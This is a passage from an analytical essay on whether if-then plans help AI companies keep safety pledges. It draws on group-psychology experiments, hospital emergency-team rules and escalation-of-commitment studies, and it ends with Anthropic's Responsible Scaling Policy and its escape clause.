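Publicity works best when a promise is specific, with or without an "if", because outsiders can tell what would count as breaking it. But they also have to find out when the company breaks it. Williams and Freund note that under its new framework, Anthropic still sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Publicity can also make the ostrich problem worse, because a company that expects to be embarrassed by a test result has one more reason not to look for it.

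### One pledge that fails twice

A hypothetical company pledges, "We will have outsiders test every major model for dangerous abilities, and we will fix what they find before release." Its executives think keeping the pledge is worth $15 million per model, mainly because it makes a disaster less likely. The figure is invented to help show what if-then wording can change.

In the spring, the company is about to release a model, and no rival is about to do the same. Delay would cost only $2 million a week, or $8 million for four weeks, so the executives would gladly wait. But each team thinks another team has booked the testers, so the company releases the model untested.

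In the autumn, someone remembers, rather late, to book the testers for the next model. In launch week, the testers report that the model gives useful advice on making a weapon, and engineers need four weeks to fix it. A rival is launching in a few days, so each week of delay now costs $10 million. The executives compare the $40 million cost of delay with $15 million and release the model.

Suppose the company had worded the pledge like this: "If we start training a major model, then the head of evaluations will book outside testers that week. If the testers find a dangerous ability, then the release manager will postpone the launch until engineers have fixed that ability."

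This would very probably have prevented the failure in the spring. One person has the job, and she can hardly miss the start of a training run. A recurring entry in her calendar might have worked just as well.

In the autumn, the new wording might help by saving time. If the testers can start on an early version of the model and report three weeks before the launch, the fix will delay the launch by only one week. That delay costs $10 million, which is less than $15 million, so the executives wait. They want safety no more than before, but keeping the pledge has become cheaper.

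If the dangerous ability appears only in the finished model, the delay is still four weeks. The release manager cancels the launch date, as the plan requires. The executives meet that afternoon, repeat the same calculation and restore the original date. The plan's wording has forced them to make the decision openly without giving them a reason to decide differently.

Publicity could give the executives a reason to wait, if they expected a scandal to cost the company more than the missing $25 million. An agreement with the rival could also give them one. If both companies waited, a week of delay might cost $2 million again, as it did in the spring. The four weeks would then cost $8 million, and the executives would keep even the original pledge, provided that someone had booked the testers.

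## Whether groups and organizations gain from if-then plans

Small groups have done better in laboratory experiments after making an if-then plan together, but only a few such experiments exist, and nearly all come from one research team. Searches found no randomized test in a firm, a public body or a permanent team. Evidence also comes from hospitals, many of which have written rules that tell staff when to call an emergency team. In studies of these rules, staff called late or not at all for between a fifth and more than half of the patients who met the criteria.

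### Why a group might need a plan

A collective if-then plan is one that a group makes for itself, in the form "if Y arises, then we will do X". For example, a family might plan that "if we go shopping during a pandemic, then we will keep two metres away from everyone else".

A group may strongly want to reach a goal, know what it takes and be able to do it, yet still not do it. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2012), in *Collective Action Control by Goals and Plans*, call this the collective intention–behaviour gap. Like individuals, these groups may start late, get distracted or carry on with something hopeless. They also have problems that a person acting alone doesn't have. Members may hold back because they suspect that others are leaving the work to them, or nobody may feel responsible for a necessary step. The latter happened at the company in the previous section that released its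 spring model untested, because each team thought the other had booked the testers.

A plan with "we" in it might not help with this. Unlike the jogger's plan, "we will book the testers" leaves unclear who will call them. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer first expected this vagueness to spoil the effect of planning, according to *How can we master the 2020 Coronavirus pandemic?*, a review of their own research. Their early results suggested otherwise, but they mostly chose tasks in which all the members could do the same thing at the same time, so it hardly mattered who "we" meant.

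### Experiments with groups of three

The review describes a 2015 experiment on decisions in which each member of a team has different information. Suppose three people have to choose between three job applicants. Each has read about the same six advantages of the weakest applicant but only three of the strongest, and those three are different for each person. Together they know nine advantages of the strongest applicant and six of the weakest, so they should find the right one if they share what they know. Teams usually don't find the right one, because they mostly discuss what everybody has already read.

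Thürmer and colleagues gave three decisions like this to 28 teams of three students. The teams had up to six minutes for each decision and earned money for correct answers. All the teams resolved to go over the advantages of the options they didn't prefer, and half of them specified that they would do this when they picked up the sheet to record their decision. The teams with this if-then plan got 5 of their 42 decisions right, and the other teams got none right.

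This is a fairly good test of the if-then form, because both groups of teams had the same strategy. But with the plan, 37 of 42 decisions were still wrong. The published significance test also seems to treat the 42 decisions as independent, although they came from only 14 teams, so the result is less certain than it looks. In a second experiment, 51 students each watched an animated discussion. Of the 29 with the if-then plan, 14 chose correctly, compared with 4 of the 22 without it. The difference is clearer, but these students weren't working in a group.

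*Planning and Performance in Small Groups* (Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer, 2017) tested physical endurance in groups of three students. Each group stood in a triangle and held up a heavy ball together, each student with one arm outstretched, for as long as they could. After a first attempt, some groups made the plan "if our muscles hurt, then we will ignore the pain". The plan also had them tell themselves at that point that they could do it. Others made the same plan with "I" and "my". The remaining groups resolved to ignore the pain in nearly the same words but without the "if". Then they all tried again. The table gives the average times for the 47 groups in the analysis.

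| What the group resolved | Groups | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" resolution without "if" | 14 | 191 seconds | 142 seconds | −49 |
| "I" if-then plan | 10 | 213 seconds | 182 seconds | −31 |
| "We" resolution without "if" | 12 | 194 seconds | 176 seconds | −18 |
| "We" if-then plan | 11 | 140 seconds | 160 seconds | +20 |

Judging by the last column, if-then plans and the word "we" each helped, and both differences were statistically significant. Only the groups with a collective if-then plan talked roughly as much during the second attempt as during the first.

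The other columns show that the groups with a collective if-then plan improved from a very low start, and on the second attempt they still held the ball for less time than the groups with the "we" resolution. They hadn't yet made their plans at the first attempt, so the plans can't have caused the low start. Thürmer and colleagues think these groups may have been physically less suited to the task, and the result was much the same when they adjusted for the students' height. But a group that gives up early has more strength left for a second attempt, and a group that does unusually badly once will probably do better the next time anyway. Some of the 20-second gain is probably due to these effects rather than to the plan.

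Their second experiment tested whether collective plans work because they get people to talk. This time all 38 groups in the analysis had an if-then plan, worded with either "we" or "I". Half the groups could talk freely, while the others had to keep quiet, wear headsets and look at separate marks on the wall.

| Change between attempts | Talking allowed | Talking hindered |
|---|---|---|
| "We" if-then plan | −22 seconds | −37 seconds |
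| "I" if-then plan | −51 seconds | +1 second |

The collective plan did better than the individual plan when people could talk, and worse when they couldn't. This overall pattern was statistically significant. People often conclude from it that hindering communication harmed the groups with a collective plan, but that narrower effect was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The experiment also had no groups without a plan, so it can't show whether either plan was better than none. If collective plans depend on talking, they may suit a team in one room better than a company whose evaluators and product managers rarely meet, but the evidence for this is weak.

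The experiment most relevant to rival companies did not use live groups. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2020), in *Strategic Self-Regulation in Groups*, asked 134 students to set ticket prices for an airline. On each route, their airline and another airline could each charge the standard price or a discount price. If both charged the standard price, each might earn 5. If only one offered a discount, it would earn 7 and the other would earn 2. If both offered a discount, each would earn 3. An airline therefore earns more by offering a discount, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither offers one than if both do.

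Each student's airline was in an alliance with some of the others. Before playing, some students planned that when they were about to decide, "we" would make sure the alliance got the highest payoff. Others made a similar plan for their own airline, and the rest planned only that they would have to make a decision.

| Plan | Standard price against an alliance member | Standard price against an outsider |
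|---|---|---|
| For the alliance | 4.8 of 8 routes | 2.6 of 8 routes |
| For the student's own airline | 2.5 of 8 routes | 2.4 of 8 routes |
| Neutral | 2.3 of 8 routes | 1.9 of 8 routes |

The collective plan roughly doubled cooperation within the alliance. It made no significant difference to cooperation with outsiders, or in an investment game the students hadn't planned for. Half of the students also had the explicit goal of maximizing the alliance's revenue, but this goal by itself had no significant effect.

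The students stuck to a plan that reduced their own earnings, whereas planners in the card experiments described earlier gave up the planned response once it cost them money. But the students earned only about €4.50 on average, and they didn't find out what the other airlines had done until the experiment was over, so nobody had to decide whether to go on cooperating after seeing a partner take advantage of them. The experiment also had no group that received the same instruction at the same point without the if-then form, so part of the effect may come from a timely reminder to think of the alliance. And AI companies racing to launch their models are more like airlines in different alliances, where the plan didn't help.

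### Outside the laboratory

Most of these groups existed only for the experiment and worked together for a few minutes. Their members were students, and one team, centred on the University of Konstanz, ran the studies. Thürmer and colleagues say that the effects on groups are about as large as those on individuals. But the samples were very small, so publication bias has probably inflated these effects. Thürmer and colleagues do acknowledge that none of their studies included experienced decision-makers, and they leave open whether collective plans work in the field and how whole organizations could use them.

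The closest thing to a field test is *Goal Pursuit in Organizational Health Interventions* (Lehmann, Brauchli and Bauer, 2019), which followed a programme to improve working conditions in 29 wards of a Swiss university hospital. Representatives of each ward spent four days in workshops, where they wrote action plans, and the researchers counted how many had an if-then form. Six months later, 385 nurses rated how much difference the programme had made. Ratings were higher in wards with a larger share of if-then plans.

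Less than a third of those nurses had been to the workshops, so the plans may have helped people who hadn't written them, which would be good news for companies. But nobody assigned the wards a form for their plans, and a well-organized ward might both write more precise plans and get more out of any programme. The nurses also rated how much difference they thought the programme had made, which doesn't show whether anyone carried out the plans.

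### When hospital staff should call for help

Patients whose hearts stop on ordinary hospital wards have often shown signs of getting worse hours earlier. Many hospitals therefore have a medical emergency team, which brings intensive-care skills to the bedside, and a list of criteria for calling it. Under a typical rule, staff must call the team if a patient's breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure or other readings pass certain limits. Some hospitals combine the readings into an early-warning score, which rises as the readings move further from normal. These rules are small-scale if-then commitments that staff have to apply every day.

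The best-known test of such rules is the MERIT trial, which Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) summarize in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*. Twelve randomly chosen Australian hospitals introduced an emergency team, while 11 others carried on as before. The 12 hospitals spent four months preparing their staff with lectures, videos and booklets. They put the criteria on posters and on every identity badge.

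Over the next six months, the hospitals with the new system made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. So written triggers, together with a team to call and a lot of publicity, increased the number of calls. But staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care.

Patients did not clearly benefit either. Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care came to 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the new system and 5.9 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was too small to settle this. Its investigators estimated that detecting a 30% reduction would have required more than 100 hospitals. The criteria may also have been poor. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, notes that fewer than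 half of the patients who urgently needed intensive care had met them. It also notes that staff referred about 90% of the patients who did meet them to intensive-care doctors, with or without the new system. Staff may therefore have got help in another way in some of the cases where they did not make a call.

Later studies found somewhat better compliance. Difonzo's *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (2019) reviewed 31 studies published between 1995 and 2017. In nine of them, staff called late or not at all for between 21% and 57% of the patients with recorded grounds for a call. The delays ranged from 15 minutes to a day. At another hospital, according to *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score among acute care nurses*, staff had followed the whole procedure in only 12 of 144 serious adverse events (8%), such as cardiac arrests.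 The figure is so low partly because the hospital reviewed only cases that had ended badly and counted any departure from the procedure as a failure.

### Why the call doesn't come

Staff can miss a trigger because nobody has taken the reading. In most of the studies that measured how often staff recorded the breathing rate, they did so only about 15% of the time. Staff also miscalculate scores. In a simulation, only 11% of nurses trained to use an early-warning score worked it out correctly. In a study of real patients, 19% had wrong scores, and errors were more common when accuracy mattered most, at high scores.

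In other cases, staff see the trigger but don't call. In one study of missed calls, the most common explanation (52%) was that staff believed they had the situation under control. In a survey of Canadian nurses, 76% said they would alert the patient's own doctor before the emergency team, and 15% feared criticism for calling the team. In another survey, 62% of nurses saw the doctor in charge as a major obstacle. Difonzo also cites a study in which doctors delayed more often than nurses (29% against 18%), so timidity among junior staff isn't the whole explanation.

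If-then plans might help a nurse remember to take a reading. It is harder to see how they would help a nurse who doesn't follow a rule because she has decided that the patient is fine, or because she expects trouble from the doctor. She remembers the rule and still cares about the patient, but she follows her own judgement, or her superior's, instead, and is sometimes right to do so.

Better monitoring doesn't necessarily solve this, because staff can notice more triggers without acting on them. One hospital compared ordinary wards with wards where machines took the readings. Staff had properly documented the readings of 96% of patients on the automated wards and 74% on the others. Yet failures to call the team were more common on the automated wards, at 81% compared with 53%. This may be partly because machines that take more readings catch more triggers, and each trigger is another chance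 to miss a call.

Responders can also fail to come when called. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system at a Nigerian teaching hospital* reports that staff called a new emergency team 95 times in seven months. Nobody came to 11 of these calls, and all four team members never came to the same call. Members who stayed away said they had been busy with other patients.

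### What raised the rate

A fixed schedule seems to help a lot with noticing warning signs. One study compared hospital wards that had to measure patients' vital signs three times a day with wards that had no such rule. Nurses on the wards with the rule calculated the early-warning score 70% of the time, compared with 2% on the others, and called the emergency team more reliably. This supports the earlier suggestion that AI companies should test their models on fixed dates.

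Time and training probably help too. At one hospital, 40% of calls were late in an early group of patients, compared with 22% in a group five years after the system began. Staff at another hospital made 49 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, more than five times the rate in MERIT. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* suggests that this may be because the hospital spent 12 months preparing, compared with four in MERIT. But patients recovering from major surgery need more help than the average patient, so the two rates aren't really comparable.

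Many hospitals also let staff call simply because they are worried. Worry was the most common reason for calls about 3,841 patients who went on to intensive care or a similar unit. It played a part in 64% of calls and was the only reason in 22%, according to *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality among patients admitted to the intensive care or step-down unit*. Without this vague trigger, staff might have called later for patients whose readings were still within the limits.

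An AI company could do something similar by letting any evaluator delay a launch for two days, regardless of the test scores. It would have to make sure nobody suffers for using this power, since even nurses worry about being criticized for making a short phone call to ask for help. A two-day delay costs a company much more than a phone call costs a hospital, so evaluators would probably need stronger protection than nurses do.

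### Three people instead of one

The jogger writes her own plan, sees the clock and goes jogging. A hospital splits these jobs among a committee that writes the rule, a nurse who sees the reading and an emergency team that responds. An AI company divides them in much the same way, and something can go wrong each time one person depends on another.

| Step | In a hospital | In an AI company (invented examples) |
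|---|---|---|
| The observer applies the author's rule | A nurse works out the score wrongly | A new evaluator reads the threshold differently from the person who wrote it |
| The observer tells the actor | A nurse rings the ward doctor instead of the team | An evaluator tells a manager, who asks for one more test |
| The actor responds | The team is busy with other patients | The security engineers are busy with the launch |

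Suppose each of the three steps works nine times out of ten, and the steps fail independently. The whole chain then works about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Adding a committee that has to approve the response would lower that to 66%. Adding a second person who can also raise the alarm would increase it, so the effect of adding people depends on whether they can block the response or start it.

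The division of labour also weakens the psychological case for if-then plans. In the ball experiments, every student read the plan, repeated it silently, pictured it and wrote it down, which took about five minutes. A nurse who joins a hospital two years after the committee wrote its rule may have read it during training, but she hasn't rehearsed it this way, and reading a rule isn't the same as deciding to act on it. A company has the same problem whenever it replaces an evaluator, and its threshold may have been set before anyone on the team joined.

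This may not stop the plans from working, because people can benefit from plans that somebody else wrote, as the drinkers in the section on effect sizes did. A company could ask each new evaluator to adopt a plan such as "if a score is above the limit, then I will phone the release manager before I finish my report". The release manager would adopt a plan for what to do when the phone rings. Both would have to adopt plans again when the framework changes.

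Members of a group can make if-then plans that use "I" rather than "we" but serve a common goal. Wieber and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of four schoolchildren put together a puzzle. Each child could work on only one quarter of it and had to hand over pieces that belonged to the others. In some groups, the children planned that if they saw a piece of the brown butterfly, they would immediately give it to the right child. These groups scored higher, mostly because they cooperated more. Every child knew what to look for and whom to give it to, whereas a company's staff can't learn their individual tasks from a published promise that "we will" put safeguards in place.

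If-then plans are easier for a hospital to follow than for an AI company in several ways. The trigger is a number that a nurse can read at the bedside, the first response is a phone call, and hardly anyone on the ward benefits from skipping the call. Staff also get plenty of practice. An AI company may meet its trigger once a year, has to infer from tests that it has done so, and can lose a great deal of money by responding.

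In other ways, the company's task is easier. A nurse on a night shift may be looking after many patients and has only minutes to act. A company has only a few major models to watch, weeks in which to test them, and senior people who will read the results. The hospitals' failure rates are therefore not a forecast for AI companies. A company is much less likely than a busy ward to miss a reading, but an evaluator may find it as hard as a nurse does to bypass a superior.

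## Plans to stop, and the cost of rigid plans

People can use if-then plans to stop doing something as well as to start. In laboratory experiments, people with a plan were more willing to abandon a disappointing strategy, and groups with a plan spent less on a troubled project. But nobody in these experiments had to give up something that was going well, as a company does when it pauses work on a successful model. Plans can also keep people doing something that doesn't work, which is what most worries those who think AI companies should be free to revise their safety commitments.

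### Starting and stopping

Most of the plans in earlier sections help people start something, such as jogging, voting or having a mammogram. A plan to start one thing doesn't necessarily stop another. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, in *Goal Implementation*, describe a study by Verplanken and Faes in which people who planned to eat healthily ate more healthy food but didn't cut down on unhealthy food.

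Plans seem to work better against a habit when they specify what to do instead. In a study by Holland and colleagues, people planned to recycle things they usually threw away and were still recycling two months later. In the laboratory, plans have also helped children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder hold back a response when they saw a stop signal.

Companies usually word a pause as something they will not do, so it resembles a plan to avoid crisps more than a plan to recycle. A company could add a replacement action, such as "If a model passes the threshold, then the training team will spend the next month on safeguards." Staff might find this easier to follow than an instruction to stop, although nobody has tested it.

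### Leaving a disappointing strategy

People often put more money or effort into something that is failing, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Sleesman (2012) gives the example of the American government's support for the financial firm AIG, which began at $85 billion and grew to $172 billion as new problems arose. People may persist because of what they have already spent, because they feel responsible for the original decision, or because they think they have nearly finished.

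Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, tested whether a plan helps people quit a failing approach. Their comparison of planning to switch with planning to think was mentioned in an earlier section. They gave 183 people in Hamburg what looked like a test of general knowledge. Each person chose to see one, two or three questions at a time and had to explain the choice in writing to the experimenter, because people who have justified a choice tend to stick with it. The choice actually had no effect on participants' results.

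Some people then started the test straight away. The others first told themselves "I will only work with the best strategy!" Some of them added nothing to this, and some added "If I receive disappointing feedback, then I'll switch my strategy!" The rest added a plan with the same trigger, but their planned response was to think about how well the strategy was working.

All the feedback from the computer was invented. On the first ten screens, it showed everyone scoring points half the time. On the next ten, it showed some people scoring on nine screens and others on only one. It then showed a message rating their performance on the first ten as mediocre, and offered them the chance to change strategy.

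| What people had resolved | Changed strategy after a decline | Changed strategy after an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| Goal and plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Goal and plan to think | 70% | 35% |

Overall, about 57% of people who had planned to switch did so, compared with about 36% of those who had made no resolution. Setting a goal alone made almost no difference. The last row shows the sensitivity to recent results mentioned earlier, but each percentage in the table comes from only 22 to 24 people, and this pattern was not quite significant in the main analysis (p = 0.07).

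In a pilot study with a similar plan, planners abandoned their strategy more often than other participants, even though they were no more dissatisfied with it. The plan apparently changed what they did about their dissatisfaction. This is encouraging for a company whose managers can see that a test result is bad but are slow to respond.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the if-then form, because the people with only a goal weren't told to consider switching. A plain resolution to switch after bad feedback might have worked just as well. More than four in ten of those who had planned to switch didn't, although switching took only a click and they had no money at stake in the test.

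Henderson and colleagues also asked 48 people in New York to imagine commuting to a new job. They chose a bus, train or car service and justified the choice to an imaginary boss. Everyone had the goal of using only the best mode of travel. Some also had a plan to switch if they got disappointing feedback about their punctuality, and the others had a plan to think if they did. They then learned that they had been arriving late more and more often and that the boss was unhappy. Everyone was asked how likely they were to keep travelling the same way, and half had only 5.5 seconds to answer. The table shows the answers reversed, so 7 means very likely to change.

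| Plan | No time limit | 5.5 seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Think | 4.6 | 4.1 |

With no time limit, the two plans gave almost the same result. Under time pressure, people who had planned to switch became more willing to switch, while those who had planned to think did not. Each group had only 12 people, none of them really had to get to work, and there was no group without a plan. Still, the result supports the earlier suggestion that a company should cancel the launch first and deliberate afterwards, because people seem more likely to carry out a simple response than a complicated one during a hectic launch week.

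### Groups that keep paying

Giving a decision to a committee doesn't necessarily help. Whyte (1993) gave individuals and groups six investment decisions in which they had already put a lot of money into something that was failing. Groups escalated their commitment more often than individuals, and more severely.

*Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) tested whether a collective if-then plan would restrain such groups. Thirty-nine groups of three students each acted as a city council committee funding a new kindergarten and made three decisions about the funding. Before the first, the students read only good news, such as a donation of land. By the second, the news was mixed. By the third, the kindergarten had opened, but there was oil in the sandbox and the other news was mostly bad.

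Each time, the students learned that continuing as planned would take at least half of the available budget, which was €350,000, then €250,000, then €350,000 again. Anything they didn't spend would go to other public projects, such as the upkeep of schools and hospitals.

All the groups had the goal "We want to make the optimal investment decision in each phase!" Some added an if-then plan with the trigger "If we are about to make an investment decision". Their planned response was to look at the project like impartial outsiders who had played no part in the previous decisions. The other groups resolved to judge the project the same way, but without the "if" clause.

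After the first decision, the groups with the if-then plan spent a smaller share of the budget, while the others spent at least as large a share as before. The difference was statistically significant for both later decisions. This is a better test of the if-then form than the strategy experiment, because both sets of groups here knew the same technique and only the wording differed.

In a second experiment, 46 groups could invest any amount and knew that spending less would only delay the kindergarten. Only groups without the plan raised their share as the news got worse. But at the final decision, the overall difference between the three conditions was not significant (p = 0.086). Groups with the plan spent significantly less than groups with no goal or plan (p = 0.039), but the difference between them and groups with only the goal was not significant (p = 0.081).

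No group in either experiment went below half of the budget, so none cut funding below what the project needed. Wieber and colleagues think continuing at a low level was reasonable, because nothing in the scenario suggested that the kindergarten was doomed, and the council could wait to see whether the problems could be solved. That may well be right, but it means the experiments are about spending less on a project, not stopping it.

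### When the project is succeeding

| | Strategy test | Kindergarten | Pause at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the project is going | Apparently badly | Increasingly badly | Perhaps very well |
| Planned response | Try another strategy | Judge like an outsider | Stop training or hold back the model |
| Cost of responding | One click | None to the students | Lost sales and perhaps a lost lead |
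| How long the response lasts | A moment | One meeting at a time | Weeks, months or longer |

The top row matters most. The trigger in the strategy test was "disappointing feedback", but the result that triggers a pause for an AI company may be excellent commercial news, because a model that can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work is probably also very useful to drug companies.

In the experiments, leaving the old strategy or spending less was meant to serve a goal people already had, and if-then plans helped them overcome their wish to justify an earlier choice. A company that pauses gives up money it could earn, and it wants to continue because of future profit rather than attachment to past spending. An if-then plan that helps people admit a mistake won't help much if launching the model would be a commercial success.

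A pause also has to last. The student who changed strategy had to decide only once, but executives can reconsider a pause at any time, and each week of waiting adds to its cost. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether a plan would help them maintain a pause.

Self-justification may still affect a company's judgement. The executives who decide whether a model is dangerous often approved its training and told investors about it. They could adapt the kindergarten plan: "If we are about to decide on a launch, then we will judge the test results as if a rival had built the model." This might make them more willing to see a danger. But even a neutral observer could conclude that the danger is real and that pausing alone would do little good.

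The experiments are a closer match for safeguards that aren't working. Suppose a team has spent eight months on a filter, and outside testers keep getting around it. The team may want to patch it again because it has already put so much work into it. A plan such as "if testers break the filter a third time, then we will try a different design" has the same form as the plan to switch strategies, and the project is failing, as in the experiments. Plans like this could improve a company's safeguards without requiring it to give up a successful product.

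### What a plan can cost

A plan can make people miss other opportunities, as the students listening for "Laura" and "mouse" did. Masicampo and Baumeister studied this problem in a 2012 paper in *Social Cognition*. Scientific American's *Concrete Plans Curb Creativity* describes volunteers who did some tasks online and had to remember to look up the actor Bill Murray's date of birth afterwards. Those who tied their plan to a particular website were somewhat less flexible in how they looked it up.

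People sometimes notice the better opportunity and still don't take it. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe an experiment by Häfner in which people had to fill in a questionnaire at the end of the session. Partway through, the computer appeared to crash, and the experimenter said getting help would take about five minutes. The questionnaire was lying next to the screen. Of the people with only the goal, 57% used the time to fill it in, compared with 34% of those who had an if-then plan.

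Almost everyone (98%) said they had noticed the opportunity, but 38% thought the experimenter wouldn't want them to take it. When Häfner excluded those who thought this, the planners no longer did worse. The planners seem to have felt obliged to follow their plan. Similarly, a company's engineers could find a better safeguard than the one in its published framework but keep to the published one because outsiders expect it.

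People who felt that others demanded perfection of them, and who were very sensitive to criticism, made less progress after forming if-then plans. This is a small exception to the general pattern, but it may be relevant to AI companies that publish their plans, since they also have many critics.

People can also be slow to notice that a plan is bad. Jaudas, Achtziger and Gollwitzer asked people to find the shortest way through mazes and told them that a green arrow would mark shortcuts. Some made the plan "if the green arrow appears, then I'll quickly press the button". The arrow was right only 30% of the time. Planners were slower to give up on it than people who had only the goal when they had to work out for themselves that it was unreliable, but not when the experimenter told them that they were failing.

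As in the maze without feedback, a company often can't tell whether its safeguards are working. A filter that has never caught anyone planning an attack may have deterred attackers, missed them or had none to catch. Unless somebody tests the filter, the staff who maintain it have no more reason to question it than the planners had to question the arrow.

Making many plans at once can also weaken their effect. According to a press release from University of Chicago Press Journals, Amy Dalton and Stephen Spiller studied people who made specific plans for several goals, such as a plan to eat a salad with low-fat dressing in the cafeteria at lunch the next day. Planning is known to help with a single goal, but people with many goals can feel overwhelmed. A safety framework may contain dozens of commitments, though a company can divide them among its staff. The effect probably depends on how many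 commitments each person has to carry out, so one safety officer with 30 tasks may do worse than ten people with three each.

### When planners let go

However, there is evidence that people drop plans that no longer serve a goal. Seehausen, Bayer and Gollwitzer gave people a goal and a plan, then told some of them that they no longer needed to reach the goal. The plan had helped people remember the planned situation, but this advantage disappeared for those who were told this. In the card experiments described earlier, planners also gave up the fastest card when it lost them too many points.

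People can also limit a plan in advance. Achtziger asked people to plan not to judge football fans negatively, but told them that the plan applied only when they heard a tone. The plan affected their reactions only when the tone sounded. This is a little like an escape clause in a safety commitment, except that anybody can tell whether a tone sounded. A company has to judge whether its rivals are being reckless enough to justify setting its commitment aside, and it has a lot to gain from deciding that they are.

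Bieleke and colleagues, drawing on 2008 work by Gollwitzer and colleagues among others, describe balancing tenacity and flexibility as one of the challenges of pursuing any goal. They think if-then plans help people do this. Gollwitzer and Sheeran are more cautious in their 2025 review. They suggest that a better understanding of planning might help people achieve "flexible but tenacious goal pursuit", but this doesn't show that plans already produce it.

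The maze and card experiments seem to conflict on how easily people abandon a plan, but the results may differ because a plan's harm was easier to notice in the card game. A bad card took points away at once, while an unreliable arrow in the maze only led to a slightly longer route. If companies respond the same way, they will tend to drop commitments that cost a lot of money and keep ones that are merely useless. A two-month delay shows up in the accounts immediately, but an ineffective filter can run for years without anyone noticing. This extrapolates from students playing computer games, but it suggests that flexibility won't ensure that companies drop the right commitments.

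### How binding a safety commitment should be

People disagree about whether AI companies should be able to revise their safety commitments easily. Supporters of strict commitments worry about motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to do. A week before launch, executives have a strong incentive to conclude that the test was flawed or the danger exaggerated. These supporters want companies to decide early and to word the decision tightly enough to leave little room for excuses.

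Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. But in 2026, after leading the work on Anthropic's looser framework, he argued that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once thought. A good commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, but one based on a wrong forecast may require the company to spend a great deal on measures that do little for safety.

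One of his examples is security, where Anthropic's earlier framework led the company to concentrate on preventing theft of model weights. He thinks this was partly worthwhile, but worries that it took effort away from many small improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. He also fears that staff who find a measure unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He would rather companies publish ambitious but achievable goals and revise them as they learn more.

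Doerflinger and colleagues say that people can easily plan a specific action when they have the relevant information, but find it difficult when circumstances are likely to change unpredictably. For those cases, they suggest planning to deliberate. Circumstances in AI development are also likely to change unpredictably.

It helps to write the disagreement down as a comparison. Suppose a company either binds itself completely to a commitment or stays free to revise it. Binding is better if

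p × m × B > (1 − p) × k × C

Here p is the chance that the commitment turns out to be good. If it is good, m is the chance that a company free to revise it would drop it anyway, and B is the harm from dropping it. If it is bad, k is the chance that such a company would drop it, and C is the harm of having to keep it.

For example, suppose that B and C are equal, and that a company free to drop its commitment would drop a good one half the time (m = 0.5) and a bad one 80% of the time (k = 0.8). If there is a 60% chance that the commitment is good, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.32, so it hardly matters whether the company binds itself. If the chance is 80%, they are 0.40 and 0.16, and binding is clearly better. Two people who agree about how executives behave could therefore still disagree about binding, because one trusts the forecast more.

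The psychological evidence is relevant to m and k, but we can't use it to estimate their values for a company. The card experiments suggest that m could be high when keeping a commitment is expensive. The maze experiment suggests that k could be low unless somebody checks whether the commitment is working. If k is low, the freedom to revise is worth less than it seems, because the company will keep most of its bad commitments anyway. So a company that wants flexibility for Karnofsky's reasons should be especially willing to have outsiders test its safeguards.

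We can learn almost nothing about p, B or C from the experiments. Whether a safeguard designed today will suit the models of 2028 is a question about AI, and experts can get such questions badly wrong, as they did when they predicted the results of the novice biology trial. The strategy experiment couldn't even show that people who switched had made a better decision, since all the strategies were equally good.

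The experiments don't show that binding people to a plan works either, because everyone in them was free to ignore the plan, and many did. The formula also assumes that a strictly worded commitment binds the company, but if a company can rewrite its framework the week before a launch, it can revise its commitment however strict the wording is.

A company could get some of the benefits of both approaches by revising its framework and launching models at different times. It might review every safeguard each January, using new test results, and apply any changes only to models it hasn't begun to train. During a launch, it would follow a simple plan: if the model passes the threshold, then the release manager cancels the launch date. The company would then do its careful thinking in a quiet month and need only a simple action in a busy week, which is when the commuting study suggests each works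 best.

The drawback is that the company might have to follow a bad rule for one whole model. AI is developing so fast that a year between reviews may also be too long, but adding reviews would bring revisions closer to launches. The company would still need someone who could stop it from changing the review rule itself.

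## What happened when companies came near their own triggers

Anthropic and OpenAI have each had a model they thought might have reached one of their capability thresholds. Both strengthened their safeguards in response, and OpenAI also paused some of its work on the model. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it, and OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework within two weeks of announcing that a model might have reached the top threshold. Both companies also paused work in 2026 after incidents for which their frameworks didn't require a pause.

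The argument from analogy assumes that a company can find substitutes for whatever makes if-then plans work in individuals, and that companies break safety promises for reasons those substitutes address. These episodes are a rough test of both premises. They suggest that a written commitment can get a company organized, but give much less reason to think that it will make a company accept a long and expensive delay.

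### Anthropic's promise and its escape clause

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any other AI company had one. It listed levels of dangerous ability and the set of safeguards each would require, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

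The promise had an escape clause from the start. Williams and Freund, in a commentary on the blog of the research organization GovAI, describe how it broadened. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version set a much lower bar, requiring only that another developer be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

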